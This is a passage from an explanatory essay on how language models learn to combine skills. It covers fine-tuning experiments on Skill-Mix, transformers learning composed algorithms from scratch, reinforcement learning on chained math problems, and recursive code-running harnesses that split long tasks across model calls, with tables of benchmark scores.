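| One, two or three skills | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's score on single skills but barely improved its score on combinations of three. Adding texts that combined skills raised the three-skill score from 5% to 37%. The single-skill score also rose slightly, from 87% to 96%, but too little to explain this improvement. If errors were independent, that rise would increase the expected three-skill score only from 66% to 88%.

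The other model, Mistral (7B), benefited more from single-skill training. Its score on three skills rose from 8% to 20%, and then to 49% with combined texts. A model may therefore combine skills poorly partly because its single skills are weak and partly because it has difficulty joining them, and the balance between these causes may differ between models.

A random sample of 8,000 texts that included three-skill texts worked better than about 10,000 texts with one or two skills, so more training data does not explain the result either. Any preference GPT-4 had for its own style when grading does not fully explain the improvement, which was similar when Claude 3 Opus graded the answers. But Zhao and colleagues measured performance only with Skill-Mix, so they showed that a model can learn to combine skills more generally, but not that this makes it better at programming or mathematics.

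### How much data composition needs

Compositional ability may also reduce the amount of data a model needs. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues tested how many examples a transformer needs to learn a combined task when it is also learning the parts. In one task, the last two characters of each word match the first two of another word. The model has to follow this trail of matches from word to word and write down the word to the right of each one it visits. The sub-tasks include copying words, copying them in reverse and following the trail.

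A 150-million-parameter transformer, trained from scratch, needed about a million examples to learn the combined task, roughly ten times as many as it needed for all the sub-tasks together. Training on the sub-tasks as well gave no significant advantage over training on the combined task alone, so Thomm and colleagues suspect that the model learned the combined task without reusing what it had learned from the sub-tasks. Three other tasks, including multiplication, gave similar results.

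Learning in the other direction was easier. After training on the combined task, the model needed fewer examples than before to learn a sub-task, which is consistent with the results on data structures.

In one variation, the researchers gave a smaller network extra training signals at two of its layers, so that it had to produce intermediate results there. It learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger network, which lacked these signals, scored zero with the same number. This is some of the most direct evidence that computing intermediate steps can reduce the need for data. But the signals also gave the smaller network information about the solution, so the gain may not come from composing alone.

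Even with the extra signals, the network needed far more examples than the models that Zhao and colleagues trained. Those models had already learned a great deal of language, and a score of 37% counted as a success. Thomm and colleagues started with an untrained network and required almost perfect accuracy. Poor reuse of parts in a network trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence about what a fully pretrained model can do.

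### Gains on standard tests

These training experiments mostly measure performance on new combinations rather than on ordinary benchmarks. *Composition-RL* (2026) goes further. It joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first supplies a number in the second, then trains a model on the joined problems with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, averaged over eight attempts.

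| Model size | After training on original problems | After training on joined problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Scores also rose on standard tests, so the benefit extended beyond the kind of problem used in training. The paper offers two explanations. The models may have learned to recombine skills, or the joined problems may have provided closer supervision of their reasoning, because a model could get the final answer right only by first solving the earlier problem. In the second case, the models could have done better on standard tests by reasoning more reliably within each problem, without becoming better at combining skills.

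A control group trained on single problems as long and as difficult as the joined ones would help to decide between these explanations.

### Composing in the harness

Researchers can also help a system compose by changing its harness, the program that runs the model. Many harnesses keep adding to the model's prompt as it works, so on a long task the prompt becomes unlike most of the model's training data. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang and colleagues studied an alternative, the recursive language model. Its harness keeps the full text in a Python program, and the model writes code to print the parts it needs to see. The code can also cut the text into pieces, send each piece to a new language model call, and combine the answers.

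Suppose the task is to count how many of 10,000 questions ask about a place. The main call can write a loop that sends the questions to other calls in small batches, collects a label for each question, and counts the labels. With 80,000 questions, the same loop runs for longer, but each call still receives a familiar kind of input. Zhang and colleagues describe such a task as "locally in-distribution".

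In one experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and the test texts had 2 to 4 million. With a recursive harness, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones, so testing only short tasks might have made the harness look like a disadvantage.

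A simpler harness, in which the model could write code but not call other copies of itself, worked well when a program alone could solve the problem, such as following links in a graph. It worked poorly when the task required judging the meaning of many pieces of text, which the recursive harness could pass to separate model calls.

The training also transferred between subjects when the same strategy worked for both. For example, training the system to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems. Transfer was much weaker on eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share the training tasks' structure. Training on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, by 2.4 points on these benchmarks.

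Zhang and colleagues then trained this model on demonstrations of good strategies, mostly for the main call. The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5 on the same benchmarks in the same harness, up from 46.1. However, its training tasks were not independent of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had studied separate examples from each benchmark, then designed tasks with new content that could be solved by dividing up the work in the same ways.

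The gains also varied widely. The score rose from 51.4 to 82.0 on LooGLE, a test of understanding long documents, but only from 64.8 to 64.9 on a test of searching a large collection of web pages. RLM-27B used far fewer steps on the search test, so training had changed how it worked even though its accuracy barely changed.

### Whether the model or the program composes

In the counting example, the model decides how to divide the work and what to ask in each call, but Python runs the loop and adds up the labels. This avoids the risk that a language model would lose count after 10,000 questions. The model still has to write suitable code for each task, so no fixed program does the composing.

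The same harness can therefore help one model and hinder another. The table gives average scores on the eight benchmarks.

| Model | No harness | Code only | Recursive harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.6 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.5 | 36.5 | 46.1 |

Neither model had received further training for these results. The recursive harness raised the newer model's average by 15.6 points and lowered the older model's by 7.3. Providing a way to compose helped only when the model used it well.

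Another experiment tested composition on tasks the system could already solve individually. Zhang and colleagues selected 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and built random sequences of four, in which the system had to solve each task to unlock the next. If combining the tasks had added no difficulty, it should have completed about 90% of the sequences (0.975⁴), or more because it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2%. After it was trained to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%.

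RLM-27B could already do nearly all of the separate tasks, so getting better at them can explain little of this gain. The experiment is therefore unusually good evidence that better composing improved performance, although only on sequences much like those the model had learned to divide. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model solved the separate tasks only 57.7% of the time, so even perfect composing could not have made it reliable on sequences of four tasks.

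This is another reason to name the harness in a performance specification. Composition could explain why Qwen3.8-27B scores 46.1 in the recursive harness even if the model doesn't compose within a single call, because each call might answer by a direct mechanism while the code combines the results. The further rise to 58.5 has to be explained by the change in the model, because the harness stayed the same. Much of that change was in how often the model divided up the work. The original used other calls in 43% of its attempts, and RLM-27B used them in 97%.

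Composition is also easier to study in a harness than inside a network, because the intermediate results are ordinary text and the rule for combining them is code. Researchers can change the label that one call returns and see whether the final count changes, without having to guess how a network represents that label.
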